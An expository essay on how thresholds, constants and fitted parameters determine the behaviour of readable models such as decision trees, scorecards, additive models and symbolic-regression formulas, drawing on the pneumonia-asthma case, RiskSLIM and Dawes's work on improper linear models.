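# Where behavior hides inside readable models: thresholds, constants and fitted parameters

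## What is structure and what is number in a readable model

A predictive model takes facts about a case, such as an applicant's income and debts, and returns a prediction or a decision. Many models are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can follow their arithmetic by eye. Others are short enough to print on a page. Hospitals, lenders and courts have long relied on these short models. In their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) trace points-based scores to criminal justice work in the 1920s. Short models are appealing because a person can read one, compare it with what they know and object to it.

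The structure of a readable model is its inputs, tests, operations and their order, with every number replaced by a blank. The numeric parameters are the numbers that fill the blanks, whether an algorithm fitted them to data or a person chose them. Gallego (2026), in *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization*, writes the same division as a pair ⟨τ, θ⟩, where τ is a program text with holes and θ is a list of values, one for each hole. Refitting means changing θ while keeping τ fixed. Two models with the same τ can treat people very differently, so a reader who understands τ may still not understand how the model behaves.

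### The kinds of readable model

A **decision tree** asks a sequence of questions. Each branching point tests a condition and each end point, or leaf, gives a prediction. Here is a small one for loans, in which "debt share" means the part of monthly income that already goes to repaying debts:

```
if monthly income < a:     refuse
else if debt share > b:    refuse
else:                      grant

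numbers:  a = 1,800   b = 30%
```

The letters a and b are split thresholds, the values with which the tree compares an input. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) measures a tree's complexity by its depth and its number of nodes and leaves. The loan tree has depth two, two tests and three leaves, whatever the values of a and b. The usual measure of a tree's readability therefore doesn't take its thresholds into account.

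A **scorecard** adds points for each characteristic of a case and compares or ranks the totals. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one that screens patients for sleep apnea:

```
add p1 points if age ≥ e1
add p2 points if the patient has hypertension
add p3 points if body mass index ≥ e2
add p4 points if body mass index ≥ e3
add p5 points if the patient is female
screen positive if the total > c

numbers:  points  4, 4, 2, 2, -6
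          edges   60, 30, 40
          cut-off 1
```

Blanking out the numbers hides the fact that being female lowers the score, because the minus sign is part of the number. With the numbers filled in, a reader can work out facts that no single row shows. A man screens positive on a body mass index of 31 alone, whereas a woman needs eight points from the other rows. All the points are even, so the total is always even, and a cut-off of 0 would select the same patients as a cut-off of 1. A cut-off of 2 would drop everyone whose total is exactly 2, including men whose only risk factor is a body mass index from 30 up to 40.

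An **additive model** sums one fitted curve per input, so that a person can plot each curve and read it. In the notation of Rudin and colleagues,

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p), \qquad f_j(x_j) = \sum_k c_{j,k}\,\mathbb{1}[x_j > \theta_{j,k}]$$

Here g is a fixed transformation (for a yes-or-no outcome, one that relates probabilities to the sum), and each curve f is a staircase that rises or falls by c wherever the input passes a threshold θ, though smooth curves are also common. The two body mass index rows of the apnea card form a small staircase that is 0 below 30, 2 from 30 and 4 from 40. When the steps are few and the c's are small whole numbers, the additive model is a scorecard. The structure is a list of inputs and an instruction to add. Everything a reader studies in the plots is number, including whether a curve rises or falls.

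**Symbolic regression** is a search for a short formula, with fitted constants, that matches data. Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, divide the labor: a language model writes an equation "skeleton" with placeholders where the constants belong, and a standard numerical optimizer then finds the constants that best fit the data. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (2026), a library of procedures for AI agents, applies the method to the stress σ in a material at strain ε and temperature T. Its skeleton has eight blanks, p₀ to p₇:

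$$\hat{\sigma} = S\left(1 - e^{-R\,\epsilon}\right) - D\,|\epsilon|^{p_5}, \qquad S = p_0 + p_1 T + p_6 T^2, \quad R = p_2(1 + p_7 T), \quad D = p_3 + p_4 T$$

In the library's description, every term has a physical meaning, and S is a saturation stress that falls with temperature. But S falls only for some values of p₁ and p₆. With the same formula, S would rise with temperature if both were positive.

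A **synthesized program** is source code that a search procedure or a language model produced, in place of a programmer. In one of Gallego's experiments a team of simulated agents has to divide its time between picking apples and cleaning a polluted river. Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, wrote a rule for how many agents should clean, and an optimizer filled in the numbers. Simplified, the rule runs:

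```
if pollution ≥ hi:        send share s3 of the team to clean
else if pollution ≤ lo:   send share s1
else:                     slide from s1 to s3, passing s2 halfway

numbers:  lo = 0.073   hi = 0.299
          s1 = 0.110   s2 = 0.606   s3 = 0.935
```

In the simulated world, the apples die once pollution passes 0.30. The language model had no access to that fact. The optimizer set `hi` to 0.299 by trial and error, and its five adjustments together raised the team's welfare from 1.131 with the language model's guesses to 1.328. Someone reading the finished program sees 0.299 but cannot tell that it is just below the level at which the apples die.

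A model can also mix these kinds. *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores* (2025) presents Brush, an algorithm that searches for formulas containing tree-like splits, because medical practice often combines a risk equation with if-then rules.

Structure and number are harder to separate than the blanks suggest. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, argue that interpretability belongs primarily to a model's form. Newton's law of gravity, they say, is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1, and one can predict closed orbits from the form alone. But that prediction depends on the exponent, the 2 in "inverse square". If it were 2.1, the orbits would no longer close. Physicists count that exponent as form, but the exponent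 p₅ in the stress formula is a blank like any other, filled by an optimizer. Gambhir and colleagues acknowledge that zero is also an awkward case, because a coefficient of zero removes an input from the model. Gallego's program computes the midpoint between its two thresholds with a factor of 0.5 that appears in the code but not in the list of values to tune. One therefore has to decide which numbers may change before asking what a structure guarantees.

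### Ten applicants and one loan tree

Suppose two lenders use the loan tree above. One sets the thresholds at 1,800 and 30%, the other at 2,600 and 45%. "Refuse low incomes, then refuse heavy debts" fairly describes both. Ten invented people apply to each.

| Applicant | Monthly income | Debt share | At 1,800 and 30% | At 2,600 and 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 10% | refused | refused |
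| 2 | 1,900 | 20% | granted | refused |
| 3 | 2,100 | 15% | granted | refused |
| 4 | 2,300 | 25% | granted | refused |
| 5 | 2,500 | 40% | refused | refused |
| 6 | 2,700 | 35% | refused | granted |
| 7 | 3,000 | 40% | refused | granted |
| 8 | 3,400 | 20% | granted | granted |
| 9 | 3,800 | 44% | refused | granted |
| 10 | 4,500 | 50% | refused | refused |

Six of the ten applicants get a different answer depending on where they apply, but comparing refusal rates would not show this, because each lender refuses six people. Applicants 2, 3 and 4, with modest incomes and few debts, get a loan only from the lender that uses 1,800 and 30%. Applicants 6, 7 and 9, who earn more and owe more, get one only from the lender that uses 2,600 and 45%. Only applicant 8 gets a loan from both. Both lenders refuse applicant 5, one because of debts and the other because of income, so the applicant needs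 different advice about reapplying to each.

Changing both thresholds together makes the spread wider. With an income threshold of 1,800 and a debt threshold of 45%, the tree refuses two people, and at 2,600 and 30% it refuses nine. The effect of each threshold also depends on the other. Raising the income threshold from 1,800 to 2,600 adds three refusals when the debt threshold is 30%, and four when it is 45%.

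Most of these applicants were deliberately chosen to fall between the two sets of thresholds. Ten people with incomes above 3,000 and debt shares below 30% would all get a loan from both lenders. The example shows that models with the same structure can make very different decisions, but finding out how often this happens with real structures requires measurement. Even without knowing the thresholds, a reader can be sure that only income and debt share count, that a rise in income at the same debt share never turns a loan into a refusal, and that low debts never make up for an income below the threshold.

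### Where the numbers sit

Split thresholds are only the most visible of the numbers in and around a readable model.

| Place | Example | Who or what usually sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Split threshold | the income of 1,800 in the loan tree | a fitting algorithm |
| Coefficient, or points | the −6 for female patients | a fitting algorithm, often followed by rounding; sometimes experts |
| Other constant | the exponent p₅ in the stress formula | a fitting algorithm |
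| Bin edge | the body mass index of 30 | people, before fitting |
| Cap or floor | no fewer than zero cleaners, no more than the whole team | whoever writes the code |
| Time horizon | arrest within two years of release | people |
| Decision cut-off | a total above 1 | people |
| Threshold in the target definition | the smallest overpayment that counts as one | people |

As a rough rule, algorithms fit the numbers in the middle of a model and people choose the ones at its edges, but there are exceptions in both directions. Rudin and colleagues note that experts built some medical scorecards from their own knowledge, without data. Bin edges, the values at which a scorecard divides a continuous input into bands, are often round figures that an analyst picked in advance. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), the American credit-scoring company FICO feeds its models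 banded versions of inputs such as debt ratio and average account age. An algorithm can also choose the bin edges. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a method that selects them and the scorecard's points in a single calculation.

The decision cut-off is the score above which someone acts on a case. It usually reflects a judgment about which mistakes are worse, or how many cases the staff can handle. If an office investigates the 500 highest-scoring cases each month, the 500th score is the effective cut-off, which changes from month to month and is not written in any document. Instead of a cut-off, some medical scores have another column of numbers that converts points into probabilities, say 15% for one point and 33% for two.

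The target definition specifies what the model was trained to predict, and it often has thresholds of its own. A welfare agency that wants to predict overpayments has to choose how large an overpayment must be to count, and anyone predicting arrest, illness or default has to choose a time limit. These thresholds determine which past cases were labeled "yes" in training, so they affect every fitted number in the model. They need not appear in the model itself. For example, a tree that predicts arrest within two years doesn't include the two-year limit in its splits.

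### What "hidden" means

Apart from the target definition, the numbers in a readable model are usually visible, but a reader cannot infer their effects from the model alone. The loan tree shows an income threshold of 1,800. To predict the effect of changing it to 2,600, a reader also needs to know how many applicants earn between those amounts and how many of them would fail the debt test anyway. Those counts come from data on the applicant population, which is not printed with the model.

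The training data may not determine a fitted threshold's exact value either. One tree-building method that Rudin and colleagues describe places candidate thresholds halfway between neighboring values in the data. If two neighboring incomes were 1,700 and 1,900, the candidate would be 1,800, although any other figure between them would separate past borrowers just as well. The choice of figure may decide the outcome for a new applicant who earns 1,750.

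This is a different complaint from secrecy. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, is proprietary, and Rudin and colleagues write that only its designers know the formula. An earlier article by Rudin, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), gives "black box" two meanings: a function too complicated for any human to understand, and a function that its owner keeps private. Publishing the function solves the second problem but doesn't help a reader who already has the number and cannot see what follows from it.

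Rounding can make a printed model differ slightly from the one in use. A printout may show a threshold of 30% where the software compares with 29.63%, which matters to anyone who falls between the two. Scorecard designers, on the other hand, often fit coefficients by logistic regression (a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes) and round them to whole points before the card goes into use. The rounded card is then the model, so the printed card matches it exactly. But rounding can still do damage by changing the model's structure. In an example from Rudin and colleagues, coefficients of 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30 and several smaller values become 5, 6 and zeros, which removes every input but two.

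### Three senses of transparency

People most often call readable models "transparent", a word that Lipton showed covers three different properties. These properties relate to numbers in different ways.

*Simulatability* is the strictest. A model has it if a person can take the input data and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to a prediction. The person has to be able to compute with the number 1,800, but need not know why it is 1,800 or how 1,900 would have changed the prediction. A model's size matters more than its type, and Lipton points out that a deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules fails the test.

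*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. This sense concerns numbers most directly. Lipton's example is a tree node described as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". He also warns against trusting such explanations too far, because the weight on an input depends on which other inputs the model includes. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

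*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning algorithm, for instance whether one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, as one can for linear models. It covers how the model's numbers were produced and whether a second run on the same data would produce the same ones, but not how those numbers affect people.

Later work has changed these definitions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" for a mathematical process from input to output that is open to scrutiny, so the term describes the finished model rather than its training. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the three, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The nesting looks like a mistake, because a model can be easy to simulate even when the numbers in it have no explanation. *Interpretability in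 ML*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, includes a tree of depth three that sorts images of handwritten digits by the brightness of individual pixels. Anyone can simulate it with three comparisons, and it is right about half the time, but the author could not say why the tree should split at those pixel values.

The loan tree does better, since its thresholds have an obvious everyday meaning and a child could work through it. Even so, simulating the tree or explaining its parts would not reveal that moving the thresholds changes the decision for six of ten applicants, because that depends on the applicants' data.

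### Three views

People disagree about how much this matters. One view, close to that of Rudin and colleagues, is that everything in a readable model is visible, because anyone can see which inputs it uses and exactly how. Another is that the exact numbers rarely matter, because once the structure is right, a wide range of values leads to much the same decisions. A third is that a model's behavior depends mostly on its thresholds, constants and cut-offs, which determine what it does within the limits set by its structure.

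## The case that a readable model shows all there is to know

People who hold this view usually start by criticizing explanations of black boxes. When a model is too complicated to read, its owner often supplies a second, simpler model that imitates it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original. An imitation can also produce the same outputs as the original from different variables. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation can use race even when the original formula doesn't.

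Rudin writes that interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". *DNAMite* (2024), which presents an additive model for survival times, calls a model "glass-box" if a set of simple plots describes it completely. Taken literally, the claim is correct. Anyone who has the curves and the starting constant can calculate the prediction for any case, and the function contains nothing else.

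Rudin claims that, in practice, people can see a wrong number in such a model, dispute it and correct it. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to take that into account themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. In a printed formula, they would see that the input was missing. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms contain an error. For comparison, she gives three rules that are about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check those facts in a minute, and a lawyer can ask why a man of 20 with a clean record gets a worse prediction than a man of 21.

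Reading a model can help improve the data as well. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The large gains came from interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and repeating the process.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known evidence for this view comes from a mid-1990s project at several institutions that tested ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, but one of the other methods, a rule-learning program, produced a rule that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

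The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the rule to choose whom to admit would have sent home asthmatic patients, whose low death rate depended on intensive care.

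The researchers were sure that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct this, but they couldn't tell which other patterns needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so would appear safe. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate. It also had a negative weight on asthma, but anyone could change that weight to zero or a positive number.

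In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Their data covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died, with 46 inputs for each patient. The model had 56 parts, made up of a curve for each input and ten heat maps for pairs of inputs that act together. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. The additive model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many trees and is hard to read.

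Each curve shows how much an input raises or lowers a patient's predicted risk, in log odds. An increase of one unit multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. Asthma has only two values, yes and no, and "yes" lowered the predicted risk. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) later put the reduction in the odds at 20%. That would lower a patient's predicted risk from the average of 10.9% to about 9%.

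Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to edit the curve, either deleting it so that asthma has no effect or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting a curve doesn't bias the predictions overall, because they had centered every curve to average zero over the training patients. But neither edit recovers the true danger of asthma. The records contain little information about how asthmatic patients fare without intensive care, so the height of a redrawn curve is an expert's estimate.

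They then found two more curves with the same problem. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to protect patients, probably because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers on the 1990s project had not recognized either pattern, although they too had readable models. Lengerich and colleagues estimated that chest pain appeared to reduce the odds of death by more than 30%, the largest of the three errors, and lung disease by 18%.

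Other curves revealed facts about the data. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently treated all such rates as normal and entered zero. The curve for age jumped at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues wondered whether the first jump came from retirement and the change of insurance that comes with it, and whether the second came from doctors treating people over 85 differently, though they said the second might be an artifact. They claim that the model explains its own predictions accurately, but they caution that the curves show correlations and that some would change shape if one added or removed an input and trained the model again.

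### Jumps at round numbers

The 2025 study by Lengerich and colleagues turned such oddities into a method for finding where doctors start treatment. A fitted curve can show this even if the data contain no record of treatment. For example, the danger from a failing kidney should rise smoothly as a blood marker rises, but if doctors begin treatment at a round number, patients just above it may do better than patients just below. The curve of recorded deaths drops sharply at that number if doctors follow the threshold strictly, and has a hump if they follow it loosely.

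In the pneumonia records, risk jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 but, contrary to medical expectation, dropped when creatinine (a marker of kidney trouble) rose above 5 mg/dL. The group then examined three decades of intensive-care records from one hospital. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 had smoothed out over the years, but one at 80 remained. In the latest records, risk was highest at creatinine levels between 3 and 5 and fell above 5. These records did list treatments, and the use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at a creatinine level of 3 and again at 6.

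The group used software to find the jumps rather than looking for them by eye. For each threshold in a curve, the software replaces the jump with a straight slope and measures how much worse the altered curve fits the actual deaths. A second test checks for places where a rising curve turns downward. It excludes dips, since a dip usually marks the healthy range.

This is good evidence that people can learn from fitted thresholds, but it depended on the fitting method and treatment records as well as readability. The curves came from a method built on decision trees, which can represent a sudden jump. Caruana and colleagues had found that smooth curves, though just as easy to read, missed such detail in the pneumonia data. Treatment records were needed to connect the drop in risk with dialysis. Lengerich and colleagues add that some jumps may come from sparse data, and that only prospective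 studies could establish that the treatment thresholds cause the jumps.

### Making numbers easy to read

Designers can also choose numbers that people find easy to use. Rudin's article includes a scorecard for arrest within three years of release from prison. Four rows add one point each, three for prior arrests of various kinds and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24. A fifth subtracts a point for release at 40 or older. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50%, and 2 means 73.1%. Each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

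An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose both the rows and the points. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, state the problem that it solves:

$$\min_{\lambda \in \mathcal{L}} \;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i \langle \lambda, x_i \rangle}\right) \; + \; C_0\,\|\lambda\|_0$$

Here x_i lists the facts about person i, and y_i is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. λ lists the points, so ⟨λ, x_i⟩ is the person's total, including a constant. The first term is the usual logistic regression loss, which grows when the card predicts a low risk for someone who had the event or a high risk for someone who did not. The second term adds C₀ for each input with nonzero points, which keeps the card short. The set 𝓛 contains the permitted cards, for example those whose points are all whole numbers from −5 to 5.

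The restriction to whole numbers makes the problem hard. With 20 inputs and eleven possible values for each, there are more than 10²⁰ cards. RiskSLIM searches them by repeatedly dividing the set into regions. It uses a simplified loss that is never higher than the true one to calculate the best score any card in a region could reach, and discards regions that cannot beat the best card so far. When no regions are left, the best card found is provably the best of all. In one test with 50,000 artificial cases and 20 inputs, RiskSLIM found the best card after 234 minutes. If the card proven best still predicts badly, the designer knows that the restrictions are too tight and that a longer search would not help.

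The older shortcut, rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression, can go wrong even when no input drops out. Suppose three conditions each have a fitted coefficient of 1.4. Rounding gives one point each, so a patient with all three gets 3 instead of 4.2. The small rounding errors all go in the same direction, and together they reduce the odds to less than a third of their fitted value. A search that considers the points together can choose 2, 1 and 1. Or a designer can multiply everything by five, giving seven points per condition, and divide the total by five before converting it to a risk. *FasterRisk* (2022) combines multipliers of this kind with a method that rounds the coefficients in sequence. Within minutes it produces a collection of good cards, from which experts can pick the one that makes most sense.

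Designers can also build in other requirements, such as Ustun and Rudin's examples of allowing at most three age thresholds, or requiring a card that counts being male to include hypertension or body mass index as well. A monotonicity constraint requires that the prediction never fall as a given input rises. In an additive model made of steps, this means no step in that input's curve may go down, so the reader knows the direction of the effect without looking at any number. But such a constraint can hide evidence. If the designers of the pneumonia model had required that asthma never lower the predicted risk, they would have prevented the error without learning that it existed, and might not have looked for others like it.

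Model builders can also choose thresholds for their meaning. In *BOOLXLLM*, Cheng, Kadıoğlu and Wang (2026) ask a language model to propose cut points before a search procedure assembles them into rules. Where standard methods produce conditions such as "age > 36.33", the language model suggests 35. On data from a bank's telephone marketing, it replaced a call-length threshold of 393 with 400 without reducing predictive power. This result comes from one data set, and nobody tested whether readers understood the new rules better.

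Using familiar numbers can make a model less accurate. When Caruana and colleagues trained their pneumonia model on age bands and other ranges set by medical experts, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its lead over logistic regression. Adding round numbers to a model is meant to help the reader, but Lengerich and colleagues found that round numbers in medical practice were putting patients at risk. A threshold of 35 is easier to remember than 36.33, but people may also be less likely to question it.

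### Leaving the constants out

Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to understand, or approximate, a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. Under this definition the numbers in a model hardly matter. Newton's law is equally interpretable whatever its constant, so they avoid the question of which numbers are good. They use "explainability" for the ability to connect that understanding with existing knowledge of the subject. Explainability requires some interpretability, but a model can be interpretable without being explainable. For instance, astrophysicists describe clumps of dark matter with formulas whose parameters they understand perfectly well, though they cannot say why the parameters have the values they do.

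The definition includes how the output depends on each parameter. In Newton's law, for example, force is proportional to the gravitational constant, so doubling the constant doubles every force. The definition leaves out whether a value is correct, where it came from and how it affects particular cases. Newton's law is also an unusually favorable example, because changing its constant affects only how fast bodies move along their orbits, not which orbits are possible. But moving the thresholds in the loan tree reversed the decision for six applicants out of ten.

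Under this definition, the pneumonia model is equally interpretable whether asthma lowers or raises the predicted risk of death. Recognizing that the first version is dangerous takes medical knowledge, so that recognition belongs to explainability. Rudin's claim that people can find and correct errors therefore requires more than interpretability in this sense.

### Did the doctors already know?

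One objection is that the asthma error was noticed because every doctor already knew that asthma is bad for people with pneumonia. If so, the model revealed nothing, and a wrong number that looked plausible would have gone unnoticed.

The best reply is that reading a model does take knowledge, but the reader also needs something to apply it to. The doctors of the 1990s knew as much about asthma when they looked at the neural network, but they had no weight to compare with what they knew. Readers can also find things they didn't already know or suspect. Nobody had reported the chest pain pattern in the pneumonia model before Caruana and colleagues plotted it, and nobody needs a prior suspicion to run the tests for jumps. Language models may also make the knowledge easier to apply. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, found them remarkably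 good at describing and debugging additive models, so a language model with broad medical knowledge can look at all 56 parts, including those a busy doctor would skip.

I think the reply succeeds against the charge that reading adds nothing.

The argument gives less support to the claim that finding errors requires a readable model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), researchers planted flaws in 24 clinical models, including neural networks, and let a language model submit invented patients and see the predictions. The language model found the planted flaw in 96% of blinded runs, as did a script written for the purpose. Also giving the language model the weights for two of the networks added little.

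The same audit shows that much still depends on knowing what to look for. The language model also listed relationships it had not expected, but only about one in nine held in later patients, roughly twice the rate for pairs picked at random. The descriptions were faithful but had a median of 128 terms, too many for a clinician to take in at a glance. Readability does not guarantee success either. Experiments have to establish whether ordinary readers notice a wrong number, and Amsterdam abandoned an additive model for screening welfare applications after a trial.

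Readable models keep a clearer advantage when an error has to be fixed. Someone who finds the asthma error in a neural network has to change the data or the inputs, retrain the network and check what else has changed. In the additive model, they can redraw one curve and know that all the others are unchanged.

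## The case that the exact numbers seldom matter

The idea that exact numbers seldom matter comes from psychologists who compared formulas with expert judgment. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which simple statistical formulas predicted people's outcomes better than clinicians did. Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that the formulas did not even need good coefficients, which psychologists call weights. He called a linear model "proper" if its weights were chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible, and "improper" if they were set some other way, such as by a hunch, at random, or all to the same value.

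### Random and equal weights

Dawes and Corrigan built 10,000 formulas for each of five datasets, drawing every weight at random but giving it the correct sign. They first standardized the inputs, shifting and scaling each one to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They also tried equal weights. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 would be perfect.

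| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases | Best weights, on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Grades of 90 students, judged in Illinois | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings of 111 students | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
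| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

Equal weights did better than the judges every time. They also beat regression on new cases in three of the four comparisons, because regression weights partly fit chance patterns in the sample. Dawes put the break-even point at 15 or 20 cases per input. Equal weights won on the grades data, which had nine cases per input, and lost badly on the psychiatric data, which had 78. An agency with a hundred thousand past cases is well above the break-even point, so equal weights may be convenient for it but wouldn't improve its predictions.

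Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". Dawes's best example is a dispute in Denver over which bullet the police should use. Policymakers cared about three things (stopping an attacker, serious injury and harm to bystanders) but could not agree on their relative importance. Two researchers had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each, added the ratings with equal weights, and found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them. All but eight bullets were plainly inferior to some other bullet, so any weights would have picked one of the eight.

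The argument is still popular. Cook (2013), in *Robustness of equal weights*, repeats the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's version of it. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's finding that subtracting how often couples argued from how often they had sex gave a positive number for 28 of 30 happy couples and a negative number for all 12 unhappy ones.

### Why accuracy hardly changes near the best weights

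Dawes described the problem of finding weights as having a "flat maximum," meaning that accuracy barely changes near the best weights. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, shows why. If one standardized input has a best weight of β and someone uses a instead, the share of the outcome's variance that the formula explains falls by (β − a)². The square of a small error is very small, so if the best weight is 0.9, using any weight from 0.8 to 1 reduces the variance explained by at most 1 percentage point.

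With several inputs, the loss is γ′Rγ, where γ lists the errors in the weights and R is the correlation matrix of the inputs. For his theorem, Wainer assumes k uncorrelated inputs whose best weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, and replaces each weight with 0.5. He gives the average loss as k/96 of the variance, but his integral omits the density of the uniform distribution. The correct figure is twice that, k/48, or about 2% of the variance per input. With three inputs, equal weights lose about 6% of the variance, which is still modest compared with the roughly 81% that the best weights would explain.

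One can also compare two sets of weights, w and v, directly. For standardized inputs, the two weighted sums correlate at

$$\rho = \frac{w'Rv}{\sqrt{w'Rw \,\cdot\, v'Rv}}$$

The numerator is the covariance of the two sums, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. Take three inputs that all correlate with each other at 0.5, with weights (3, 2, 1) in one formula and (1, 1, 1) in the other:

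- w′Rw = 9 + 4 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 × (6 + 3 + 2) = 25
- v′Rv = 3 + 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 6
- w′Rv = 2 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 12, because each row of R adds up to 2
- ρ = 12 / √(25 × 6) = 0.98

The first formula gives one input three times the weight of another, and the second weights them equally, but the two produce nearly the same scores.

This correlation, ρ, also determines how much accuracy is lost. If w holds the best weights, the remaining errors are uncorrelated with every input, and so with any weighted sum of the inputs. Any other weighted sum's correlation with the outcome is therefore ρ times that of the best sum. A best correlation of 0.50 would fall to 0.49.

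The result depends on how the inputs correlate with each other. If they were uncorrelated, ρ would be 0.93, and if they correlated at −0.3, it would be 0.81. The signs of the weights matter more than their sizes. With inputs correlated at 0.5 again, the weights (1, 1, −1), which have the wrong sign only for the least important input, lower ρ to 0.71. ρ can also be lower in real data than in the worked example. Dividing the equal-weights column of Dawes's table by the best-weights column gives a ρ of 0.74 for the psychiatric patients, 0.87 for the grades, 0.89 for the faculty ratings and 1 for the ellipses.

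Equal weighting also has hidden numbers, the ranges used to put the variables on a common scale. Dawes compares an applicant who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers puts the first applicant far ahead, because the grades hardly affect the total. But viable applicants score from 500 to 800 on the test and average from 3.0 to 4.0 in grades. If each number is converted to its position in its range, from 0 to 1, the totals are 1.13 and 1.30 and the second applicant wins. Dawes calls equal weighting without standardization nonsensical.

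The algebra covers the weights in a sum, not the split thresholds in a tree. Thresholds have a simpler guarantee, which *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) uses to speed up a search for good trees. In a two-leaf tree, moving a threshold past k people changes at most k predictions, so the number of errors changes by at most k. The same limit on errors holds in a larger tree as long as one refits the branches below the threshold as well as possible. A threshold can therefore move through a gap in the data without adding errors, but it may add many if it moves past many people.

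### Sloppy models in biology

Biology supplies a more extreme case. In 2007, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 published models of processes such as cell division and daily rhythms. Each is a set of differential equations with between about ten and more than two hundred numeric parameters. They calculated how much the predicted amounts of each molecule would change over time if the parameters moved slightly from their published values. (Variance-based sensitivity measures, by contrast, vary the parameters over wide ranges.)

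Suppose a model has two parameters, both reaction rates, and its output depends almost entirely on their ratio. Doubling both rates barely changes the output, but doubling only one changes it a great deal. If one rate is plotted against the other, the settings that give nearly the same output form a long, thin ellipse. Gutenkunst and colleagues call the short direction of the ellipse "stiff" and the long one "sloppy".

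Each direction has an eigenvalue, a number that measures how quickly the squared change in output grows as the parameters move that way. The distance the parameters can move before the output changes noticeably is inversely proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue. A model with 48 parameters has 48 such directions, and the list of their eigenvalues is its spectrum. In 16 of the 17 models, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the parameters could move more than a thousand times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest. Because these are relative changes, shifting the stiffest combination of parameters by 0.1% has roughly the same effect as multiplying the sloppiest by 2.7.

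The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap separating the parameter combinations that matter from those that don't. Most combinations also involved many parameters, so one cannot simply discard the unimportant parameters one by one.

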